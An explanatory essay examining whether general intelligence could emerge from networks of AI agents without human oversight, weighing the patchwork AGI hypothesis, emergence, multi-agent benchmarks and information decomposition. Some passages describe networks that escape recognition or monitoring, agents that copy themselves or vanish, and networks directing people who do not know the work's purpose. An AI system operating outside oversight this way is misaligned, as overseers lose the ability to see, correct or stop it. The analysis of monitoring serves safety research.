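# Can Human-Like Intelligence Emerge from AI Agents Working Together Without Human Oversight?

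## What is being claimed

Some researchers and commentators hold that AI agents working together could form a generally intelligent system that nobody designed or supervises. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reacting to the results. The term predates language models, and in the 1990s the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an intelligent agent by four properties, which *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) lists as autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Two or more agents that exchange messages or share a workspace form a multi-agent system.

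*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives the example of a team of agents that writes a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone, so the team has an ability that no member has.

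That conclusion depends on which tools the example gives each agent. Agent B can search but can't run code, and Agent D can run code but can't search. A single agent with all the tools might well write the report alone. The team's advantage would then come from how someone divided the tools, and would be little evidence about cooperation.

### Three assertions in one

The full claim combines three assertions: that a group of agents can do more than any of its members, that its abilities are as broad as a person's, and that it needs no people. One can be true without the others. At most the first is true of the financial team, because it produces one kind of document and a person set it up.

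Breadth is much harder to achieve. Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. They think this requires abilities including perception, reasoning, long-term memory, creativity and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want). They call a network patchwork AGI if it reaches this level although no agent in it does. Under their test, the network must routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone (surplus), and must do so across enough kinds of thinking to count as general (breadth). Breadth alone would not show that the group had contributed anything, because if every agent were already general, the network would be general too.

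Even those who take the idea seriously find it hard to define the absence of people, because a network of agents might hire humans for jobs it cannot do. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably "trivializes the notion", since a system that includes a capable person can draw on that person's general intelligence. They address this by asking who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and give people only narrow, specialised or physical tasks, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". On this reading, a network could employ thousands of people without any person running it.

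Other writers accept only the social half of the claim. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always come from social organisation, and that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of agents rather than from one enormous mind. In their account, however, "humans remain in the loop", filling some of the roles in institutions that agents also populate. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, goes furthest, asserting that agents left to interact freely "spontaneously develop the same social institutions that human societies build" within three to five days.

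### What "human-like" can mean

People may call a system "human-like" because it can do the tasks people do, including their jobs, or because its members behave as people do in groups, for example by forming institutions. They may also mean that the system has a mind.

An announcement from London's City St George's, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, describes human-like group behaviour. Agents interacted repeatedly, and each remembered only some of its own recent interactions and had no information that it belonged to a group. A shared naming convention still spread through the population without central coordination, which resembles how human customs form. This does not show that the population can do anything useful that one agent cannot, and a network could do useful work without behaving at all like a human crowd.

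A third possible meaning of human-like intelligence is having a mind. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls a system conscious when there is something it is like to be that system, from its own point of view. Neither success at a task nor a shared convention settles whether a system is conscious in this sense. The experiments on groups of agents measure task performance and group behaviour, so they provide evidence about the first two meanings but little evidence about whether a system has a mind.

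### What "without human oversight" can mean

"Without human oversight" can mean that no person designs the roles, that no person directs or checks the run, or that no human data or judgement enters the learning. Somebody designed the financial team's roles of orchestrator, searcher, reader and analyst, but the team may still run unchecked if nobody looks until the report is done. Its language models also learned from human writing. The agents that settled on a name had no assigned leader or predefined solution, but they too had learned human language and habits, so human influence was still present in the convention they formed without instructions.

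Learning with less human input is found in simpler agents. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which 10,000 agents lived on a simulated grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Nobody gave them explicit goals or rewarded them for particular actions, but evolution still produced behaviours such as travelling long distances to gather resources. However, the researchers built the world, and they found that rich sensory inputs and a large, stable environment were key to the result. Of the three examples, this one has the least human input to its learning, but it also shows the narrowest abilities, far short of a person's range. A claim that AI agents can develop broad abilities independently of people needs evidence of both breadth and independence in the same system.

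A person can direct and check a process without taking part in every step. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means acting inside the process, where a person may slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows and resource use, so that someone can step in if the process becomes unsafe. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the process, so neither need slow it down. This argument covers basic AI research, and Drexler adds that applications that act directly on the world raise different concerns. Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it, so a process may still be under full oversight when no person participates in it.

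### Weak and strong emergence

Arguments about groups of agents rely heavily on the word "emergence". In its weakest sense, it means that a whole has a property its parts don't have separately. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence and gives the example of a circle, which has a shape although the points that make it up do not. Chalmers remarks that file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties in this sense. The financial team has them too, but saying so tells us almost nothing about it.

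People usually mean weak emergence. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. When the game runs, patterns called gliders move across the grid. The rules contain no description of gliders, but anyone who applies them for enough steps will produce gliders.

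One problem with this definition is that it depends on who is doing the expecting. Bedau avoids this by calling a property weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts and their interactions, but can be derived only by simulating those interactions step by step, with no shortcut such as a simple formula.

A strongly emergent phenomenon could not be deduced from the facts about its parts, even by a reasoner with all those facts and unlimited time. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science, and writes that it "starts where scientific explanation ends". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism (the thesis that physical facts fix all the others), from strong emergence, which is not.

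Engineering claims need only weak emergence. A network of agents is software, so every message in it follows from the models, their instructions, the replies from their tools and the random numbers used to choose each word. This is consistent with the network doing more than its members could, or something nobody foresaw. Weak emergence is also enough to justify concern. If the only way to find out what a network will do is to run it, even careful tests of each agent separately will not reveal it. Strong emergence would be relevant only to a claim that the network had a mind, and then only on a view of consciousness like Chalmers's.

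Some complexity scientists would set a higher bar for calling something emergent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to using the term for any sudden jump in a score. One much-cited jump is in three-digit addition, where a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. They say emergence requires a new and simpler description of the whole that still predicts what it will do, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. They also point out that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to behave as they do. Quartz, by contrast, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms are arranged, without anyone having designed it to. By this standard the financial team is a poor example of emergence,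 since its division of labour was planned. A naming convention that spreads among agents with no assigned leader is a better example.

### From *The Society of Mind* to agent networks

The idea that intelligence might come from many limited parts goes back at least to the early 1970s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert developed it in discussions at MIT. In the late 1960s they and their students had built a robot that copied structures made of children's building blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts that they found no single method adequate even for this simple task. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to meet. It needed hundreds of small programs to work. Minsky generalized from this experience in the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he proposed that a mind can be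 built from many small agents, each of them mindless, and that joining them in societies "in certain very special ways" leads to true intelligence.

The qualification about special ways is important, and modern uses of the book tend to drop it. Minsky's agents were about the size of a subroutine, a small reusable piece of a program. Singh warns against picturing them as a human community, because they are highly specialised and people are general-purpose. An agent built on a language model is much more like a person than a subroutine. If Minsky's theory is right, mindless parts can add up to a mind when something has organised them suitably. The theory gives no reason to expect that a crowd of already capable agents will organise itself.

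Drexler applied the idea to economies rather than minds. His 2019 report describes general intelligence as a property of a system of services, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs some range of tasks, and broader services coordinate narrower ones, much as a corporation coordinates specialists who could not do one another's jobs. In a talk at EA Global, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI. In this model, agents are among the system's products and do not drive it. Drexler also argues that senior decision-makers will keep strategic choices for themselves, since an AI system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer them excellent options.

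Whether covering every human task amounts to intelligence is disputed. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They say a pocket calculator is capable but cannot draw an analogy between its functions or adapt a rule to a new purpose, and that a gifted mathematician is clearly more than a large collection of calculators. On this view, a network that covered every human task by keeping a specialist for each would be capable but not intelligent. Drexler's model addresses this objection because its services include developing new services, so the collection is not fixed. The question is then how well the system copes with a task for which it has no specialist yet, which could be tested.

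Language models made such societies easy to assemble. Minsky and Papert had thought most agents too simple to understand one another's languages. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and Faccio (2023) let the members talk in ordinary language, so they could add a new member without redesigning the rest. Their societies had up to 129 members and worked on tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them. The researchers looked forward to societies of billions of agents, some of them possibly human.

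By early 2026 agents were also meeting outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, which opened on 28 January according to *Autoreflection* (2026). Meanwhile, researchers continued to build teams of agents deliberately. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a market-inspired system for collaboration between agents. Zhenting Qi, one of the system's creators, presents it as a complement to the usual method of making each model stronger, and as a way to find out whether agents with limited abilities can organise into something more capable.

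## The argument that general intelligence could arise among agents

The most detailed case for the claim is the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which Tomašev and colleagues published in December 2025. They think a network of agents could reach general intelligence before any single agent does. They call this "highly plausible" but put no date on it. The argument has four premises:

1. Skills are uneven. Each agent does some tasks well and others badly, and different agents have different strengths.
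2. Specialists are cheaper. For most jobs, a narrow agent that is good enough costs less than the most capable model available.
3. Agents can find and hire one another, because they share common protocols (agreed formats for exchanging requests and results).
4. Delegation covers the rest. Each task goes to an agent that can do it, and if no agent can, the network splits the task into parts that some agent can do.

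If delegation works for every kind of task that people routinely do, the result is patchwork AGI.

AI models have uneven abilities. The same model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their scaffolding, the program around a model that controls which steps it takes and which tools it uses. Developers usually write scaffolding for one kind of work, and it may make an agent worse at other kinds. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have different strengths, even if no one planned a division of labour.

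The premise about cost rests on businesses choosing cheaper models that work well enough, because frontier models, the most capable ones available, are too expensive for most jobs. This demand supports many specialised agents, and engineers then put more of their effort into routers, programs that send each task to a suitable agent. Tomašev and colleagues write that AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, and that no single entity would have it. They add that people's main role would be orchestration and verification. That role involves a good deal of human oversight, which does not fit easily with the idea of a general intelligence that forms unnoticed.

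Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already connect AI systems to tools, data and one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in agents' skills. New technologies such as electricity often lowered measured productivity at first, while firms reorganised around them. If agents remain costly to deploy and connect, the network of agents will stay sparse, and general intelligence will arrive later or not at all. If standards bring that cost close to zero, the network could become dense very quickly.

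Delegation is the weakest of the four premises. The other three could all be true of a network that only processed invoices, so the argument relies on delegation to show that the network would be general. Splitting up an unfamiliar task also takes skill, because some agent has to recognize that no single agent can do the whole task, find a division that works, and notice when the assembled result is wrong. An orchestrator that could do this for any human task would need at least a rough understanding of most human tasks, so it would hardly be narrow.

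### How it might begin, and how anyone would know

Tomašev and colleagues describe a gradual and a sudden route to general intelligence. In the gradual route, developers add agents and tools until the network can do nearly all ordinary tasks. In the sudden route, the network may already have the necessary skills but lack a good way to match them to tasks. A new orchestrator, the program that does this matching, could then make the whole network more capable without any change to the other agents. A person or an automated process might install it.

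They also think general intelligence could arise without an orchestrator. Agents could ask one another for help directly if they could find out who can do what. They could also use shared collections of tools or buy skills in a market. They compare such a network to a financial market, where each trader acts on personal incentives and limited information, and prices combine what the traders know. They also compare it to a corporation, which can have goals and a picture of the world that differ from those of its employees. The market is the better model for intelligence that nobody designed, because a market needs no one in charge.

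Tomašev and colleagues worry more about an unplanned network than a deliberate one, because people who set out to build AGI from modules could at least add safeguards. An unplanned network might go unrecognised for some time. Because a network has no release date, nobody can test it before release, as a company can with a single model.

They therefore propose watching for signs that a network meets the standard of surplus and breadth. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of abilities. They would also map which agents work together to find stable, heavily used clusters that might act as "intelligence cores". Because the change may be continuous, they would track the rate of growth as well as any threshold.

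Each of these measures has a practical difficulty. Agents can copy themselves, create sub-agents or disappear, so it may be unclear which agents are members. Showing that no member could have done a task alone requires testing each one alone under fair conditions. A busy cluster in the map may just be a popular payment service. Clusters help researchers decide where to look, but only results on tasks can show whether the network has developed general intelligence.

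### Intelligence as a social product

Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from history in a 2026 essay in *Science*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence happened without any improvement in individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could manage. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and write that the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

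They expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent facing a hard problem could create copies of itself, give each a different part and combine the results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same. *Holos* (2026), which describes a very large system of agents on the web, likewise presents cooperation among many limited agents as a more plausible route to AGI than one universal learner.

The history supports the view that organisation can add a great deal to what individuals can do, but it is weaker support for the view that AI must take the same route. Evans and colleagues describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social life. If so, a single model may already hold much of what societies took millennia to work out, and it may not need a society of its own to use it. Nor did being better at tracking grain make the accounting system more generally intelligent than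 the scribe, who could also learn another trade and raise children.

### "Societies of thought" inside one model

Evans and colleagues also offer experimental evidence from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on. Kim, Lai and colleagues studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They claim that this working reads like a discussion among several people, and that the discussion helps.

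Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They used another language model to count four conversational behaviours in the models' reasoning: answering one's own question, shifting perspective, disagreeing with an earlier view, and reconciling two views. On the same problems, and after adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers than that of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and about 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective. On one organic chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included objections to its own assumptions, while V3's went straight to a wrong answer.

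Any study of this kind depends on whether the judging model can tell voices apart. Kim and colleagues tested the model on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two and 69% when there were four. That is accurate enough to detect broad differences between models, but not every voice it identifies can be trusted.

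A correlation between conversation and accuracy could have many causes, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the model's internal activity. In a smaller model derived from R1, with 8 billion parameters, they found a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy over 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they shifted the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

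In a further experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same game, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model's written reasoning became more conversational even though this was not rewarded. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues with the same correct answers. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group scored about 38% and the monologue group 28%. In a second family of models, the scores were 40% and about 18% after 150 steps.

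Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems, but their study supports a narrower claim. Its interventions used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game. The evidence for the large models is a statistical analysis of which behaviours accompany correct answers.

It is also uncertain whether debate caused the improvement. Strengthening the surprise feature made the model check its result against the target nearly six more times per problem, but a careful person working alone also checks results. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain did not come from checking or the other reasoning habits they measured. Debate could explain that part of the gain, but so could something else they didn't measure.

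Even on the most generous reading, the results provide little evidence about groups of agents, because the study didn't have separate models talk to each other. The voices within one chain of thought share the same training and can see everything written so far. They have no private information to pool, no messages to misread and no employers with conflicting interests. Separate agents may have all of these, which would give them more to gain from talking and more ways to fail.

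The findings may even weaken the case for a network. If a single model can get the benefit of disagreement by generating opposing arguments itself, one of the usual reasons for adding more agents is weaker. To support the patchwork hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that separate agents outperform a single model allowed to generate opposing arguments for just as long.

### A mathematical case for specialists

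In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a system of specialists will learn better than one large model. They picture the world as a mixture of K tasks. In the simplest system, a router sends each input to the specialist for its task.

The proof begins with the "Average Trap". A single model uses one set of parameters for all its tasks. If the best settings for translation and chess differ, the model has to use a compromise that makes it a little worse at both. The loss on each task is larger the further the compromise is from that task's best settings, and the more sharply performance drops when the settings are slightly off. Specialists have separate parameters, so they don't need to compromise.

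The larger claimed advantage concerns data. A learner does best on inputs close to examples it has seen, and covering the space of inputs takes vastly more examples as the number of dimensions (independent ways in which inputs can vary) grows. Liao and colleagues estimate that a single learner with N examples in D dimensions has an error of roughly N^(−1/D). The inputs for each task vary in far fewer ways. If the most complicated task has d dimensions, the specialists' combined error is roughly K × N^(−1/d).

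Suppose the whole space has D = 10 dimensions and each task has only d = 2. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data for the single learner but only 2^2, or 4, times as much for the specialists. The saving grows exponentially with the gap between D and d. Liao and colleagues conclude that agent systems are a necessary step towards AGI.

The conclusion depends heavily on what each side is given. The specialists get tasks that have already been separated perfectly and a router that makes almost no mistakes. The single learner gets no information about the structure of the tasks and has to cover the whole space, including regions where no data ever appear. But the paper assumes that all the data lie in a few simple regions, so a large network that discovered those regions would not have to learn about the empty space between them. The calculation therefore shows the value of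 knowing how the world divides into tasks, which a single model might learn on its own.

The two halves of the proof are also in some tension. The argument about data assumes a model large enough to fit all its training examples. The Average Trap requires the model to do worse on some tasks in order to do better on others, but a model that large need not make this trade-off on its training examples.

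Liao and colleagues allow for mistakes by the router. They multiply the chance of choosing the wrong specialist by the resulting loss, and for a neural-network router that chance grows with the square root of the number of specialists. From this they derive a U-shaped curve, with too little specialisation at one end and too many routing errors at the other. Their printed formula does not quite produce this curve, because its specialisation term also grows with the number of specialists. That term would fall only if each further split made the hardest task simpler, which the formula does not include.

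Many large models already use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues accept that this design shares the principle behind their proof, and they cite its success as support. They argue that agents go further because they can reason over many steps, use tools and work in more complicated arrangements. That is true, but the simple routing result applies equally to a single mixture-of-experts model. It therefore supports using specialised parts but does not show whether those parts should be separate agents.

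In more complicated arrangements, where one agent's output becomes another's input, the advantage described in the paper holds only if the connections keep errors under control. The chance that a chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, so ten agents that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Liao and colleagues recommend placing critics or votes where errors would otherwise build up, and say that agent systems need such dedicated design. Their mathematics gives no reason to expect a good arrangement to appear by itself. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks, while a general intelligence has to handle unforeseen ones.

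### Firms and markets consist of people

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of narrow agents could become generally intelligent by comparing it to human institutions. A research institute can solve problems that no single polymath could, and a market can use information that no single trader has. However, every member of these institutions is already generally intelligent. The examples therefore show that general intelligences can combine into something more capable, but not that narrow ones can combine into something general.

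Institutions also rely heavily on their members' general intelligence, often in ways that go unnoticed. When no department is responsible for a task, somebody notices and learns enough to handle it. A trader who sees a price rise has to work out why. An organisation whose staff could do only what was in their job descriptions would soon face a situation that those descriptions didn't cover.

The comparison with firms suits the scenario in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, much better. The report examines whether groups of agents that are each already as general as a person could reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning more capability than large human organisations have. The analogy holds there because the agents, like employees, start with general intelligence, whereas the patchwork hypothesis has to explain how general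 intelligence arises.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) offers one possible defence against the objection that covering many tasks is not enough for intelligence. It argues that people are narrower than they seem. If human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in particular fields, then an "archipelago" of artificial experts would be general in much the same way, and a network would need less to match human intelligence. This defence is incomplete without an explanation of how people move between fields, since a person with no expertise in a job can usually start learning it on the first day.

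A better defence is that agents built on language models are also generalists, though with gaps, and a network might fill one agent's gaps with another's strengths. This is probably the strongest form of the hypothesis, and it depends on the agents having different gaps. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to work at cross-purposes, but copies also tend to fail at the same things.

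Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, with one general model given different instructions. The gains then often come from doing many things at once rather than from having different abilities. They describe it as an open research question whether a group of similar models can achieve more than its members through real complementarity.

### Whether a single model will get there first

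The hypothesis also assumed that individual agents were weak. Tomašev and colleagues cited time horizons below 3 hours for most models on software tasks. A time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is above the 3-hour figure and was then the longest measured. It also gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

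ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the speed of improvement hardly changed. A five-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 2.2 to 11.5 hours. Because the lower figure is under 3 hours, the speed of improvement is stronger evidence against the assumption of weak agents than any single horizon.

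Time horizons are also measured on self-contained, well-specified tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares to work for a new hire with little knowledge of the project. Real jobs depend more on past conversations and unwritten knowledge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. A model that can finish a five-hour benchmark task is therefore still some way from replacing an employee for five hours.

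Models' abilities also remain uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because automatic checking makes training easier.

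This supports the premise about uneven skills but weakens the one about delegation. Delegation can make up for an agent's weakness only if another agent doesn't share it. If every model is poor at judging which research questions are worth asking, handing that decision to another model won't help much.

Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that current methods are not enough to produce AGI. The missing pieces they list include better memory and the ability to keep learning after training. These gaps may leave time for a network of agents to become generally intelligent before any single model does. A network could get around limited memory by dividing a long document among its agents. It is harder to see how agents that cannot learn from experience would gain that ability by working together.

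Tomašev and colleagues argue that even if one very capable model existed, using it for everything would be wasteful. If frontier models became much cheaper, specialist models might still be slightly cheaper, so businesses would continue to use a mixture of the two.

Price is a good reason to expect many kinds of agents to coexist, but it does not determine which system becomes general first. A network would save money by sending easy jobs to cheap agents and hard ones to a general model, but its generality would come from the general model. The price difference also has to cover the cost of finding a specialist, explaining the job and checking the result.

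Falling prices weaken the financial incentive to use specialists. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Specialists will get cheaper too, perhaps by the same proportion, but saving a fraction of a cent may not justify the effort of finding one. Frontier models also keep an advantage where organisations compete directly, as in cyber-defence, because a model that is good enough may still lose to a better one.

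### When agents hire people

In the weaker, hybrid version of the hypothesis, agents stay in charge but hire people for narrow jobs, such as visiting a building, running a laboratory test or giving an expert opinion on one clause of a contract. Hiring people gives the agents a way around weaknesses that all models share.

Letting the network hire people makes full coverage of tasks much easier to reach, and it is closer to how such a network would probably operate, since software cannot do physical work such as repairing a pipe. It also makes it harder to test whether general intelligence has arisen among the agents, because buying a narrow answer from a human expert may look the same as buying general judgement. A network could ask a lawyer whether a clause is enforceable, which is a narrow question, or whether the whole deal is a good idea, which calls on the lawyer's general judgement.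 One check would be to remove the people and see which tasks the network can no longer do. If it loses only physical work, the agents were supplying the general intelligence, but if it can no longer choose sensible goals or recognise bad results, the people were supplying it.

Evans and colleagues imagine a looser mixture of humans and AI, which they call "centaurs". One person may direct many agents, one AI system may serve many people, and the same person may move between such groups several times a day. These arrangements do not require agents to be in charge. In the hybrid form of patchwork AGI, by contrast, a courier, a translator and a laboratory technician might each work for the network without knowing the purpose of the work.

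## How to tell whether a group is more than its members

Researchers can test whether a team can do more than its members by comparing it with its average member, its best member, or a single agent given as much computation as the whole team. The same team can pass or fail depending on which comparison they choose.

The average score of a group's members is the easiest baseline for the group to beat. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested teams of small language models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best mixed team took a majority vote among five different models and scored 83.2%, 22 points above its members' average. But its strongest member scored 86.8% alone.

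Organizational psychologists say a team has weak synergy if it beats its average member, and strong synergy if it at least matches its best one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI. It measures how far a team falls short of its best member as a fraction of that member's score, so a team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% has a gap of 25%. The paper's teams of four models discussed each question and then voted, and their gaps on five demanding benchmarks ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

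Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, require a group to do better than its best member, not just as well. They write the condition for collective intelligence as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, S) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is agent i's result when working alone on task x, S is how the agents interact, and g is the group's result. Li and colleagues also require the group to do this without a hierarchy or protocol that someone set up in advance. That condition suits a claim about intelligence nobody designed, but it excludes most teams that businesses use, including the financial team with its orchestrator.

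The answer can depend on whether x is one question or a whole test. Suppose one agent answers every chemistry question correctly and every history question wrongly, and another agent does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each agent scores 50%, but a group that sends each question to the right agent scores 100%. The group still answers no question that both agents would have missed. Good delegation can therefore give a group a large advantage over its best member on a broad test, even if the group can't solve any problem that none of its members could solve alone.

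A group can also beat its best member when the members don't interact. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities and measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means the answer was wrong by a factor of a hundred. Five models from different developers had an average error of 1.95, and the best of them had an error of 1.80. A type of average of their five answers had an error of 1.45, because some models guessed too high where others guessed too low. Averaging several answers from the same model helped much less, since about 87% of the squared error came from mistakes the model made every time.

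### Equal computation

Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computation as one, so a fair test of whether cooperation helps would give the single agent the same total, which it could use to think longer or check its work. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) describes such an experiment, which kept instructions, tools and computing budgets constant across 260 configurations.

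Without such a control, extra thinking time may look like teamwork. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on primary-school mathematics rose from about 34% to 62%. But the gain was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The instructions asked for an answer before any explanation, so most of the models got their first real chance to reason in the revision rounds. A single agent given five times the usual text allowance gained 12.4 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test agents that revised their answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from reading other agents' work.

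Repeated attempts show the problem even more clearly. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. If ten such agents try independently, the chance that all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the group succeeds about 65% of the time. In general, if each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The group of ten does far better than its best member, but its agents never exchange a message, and one agent that tried ten times would do just as well.

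Without the checker, the same ten agents deciding by majority vote would reach the correct answer on only about one problem in 7,000. This is one reason that groups of agents may do well on tasks such as programming, where a computer can run tests, but gain little on tasks where nobody can easily recognise a good answer.

It also matters whether the attempts are independent. An agent with a 10% success rate might have a one-in-ten chance on every problem, or it might always solve the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, in which case ten attempts still solve only 10%. Real models fall somewhere in between. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, single agents scored 34.3% on the primary-school problems. If 30 attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would almost always be right, but at least one of the 30 agents was right on only 54.4% of the problems. Voting captured hardly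 any of this improvement. Going from two agents to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 points, because a larger vote only makes the model's most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

Fortuna and Bertalanič use an effective team size, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their successes. With ρ at 0.78, the average in their study, 30 copies of a model reduce random error only as much as 1.3 independent agents would, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how much a group can add.

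### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Scores can show that a group beat a baseline, but not how its members contributed. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should determine this with partial information decomposition, a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010.

The method starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to settle a fair coin toss. If X₁ and X₂ are the actions of two agents and Y is the outcome, then I(X₁; Y) is the information that the first agent's action gives about the outcome, and I(X₁, X₂; Y) is the information that the two actions together give about it.

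Williams and Beer split this total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information about the outcome that either agent's action would give. Unique information is available from only one of them. Synergy is available only from both together. (This is a different use of the word from Pappu and colleagues', which concerns scores. From here on, "synergy" means this kind of information.)

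Each agent's own information consists of its unique part and the redundancy:

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

Researchers can estimate the three totals on the left of these equations from data, but the equations have four unknowns, so they need another rule to fix one of them. A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The other three parts then follow by subtraction.

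Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (the exclusive-or function). Seeing one coin gives no information about the outcome, since the other coin is equally likely to match it or not. Both individual terms are therefore zero, and so are the redundancy and the unique parts. The two coins together determine the outcome, so all 1 bit of information is synergy.

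Now suppose both agents copy the outcome. Each alone gives the full 1 bit, and looking at both gives no more. The minimum rule sets redundancy at 1 bit, which leaves nothing for unique information or synergy. The second agent is still a useful backup if the first one fails.

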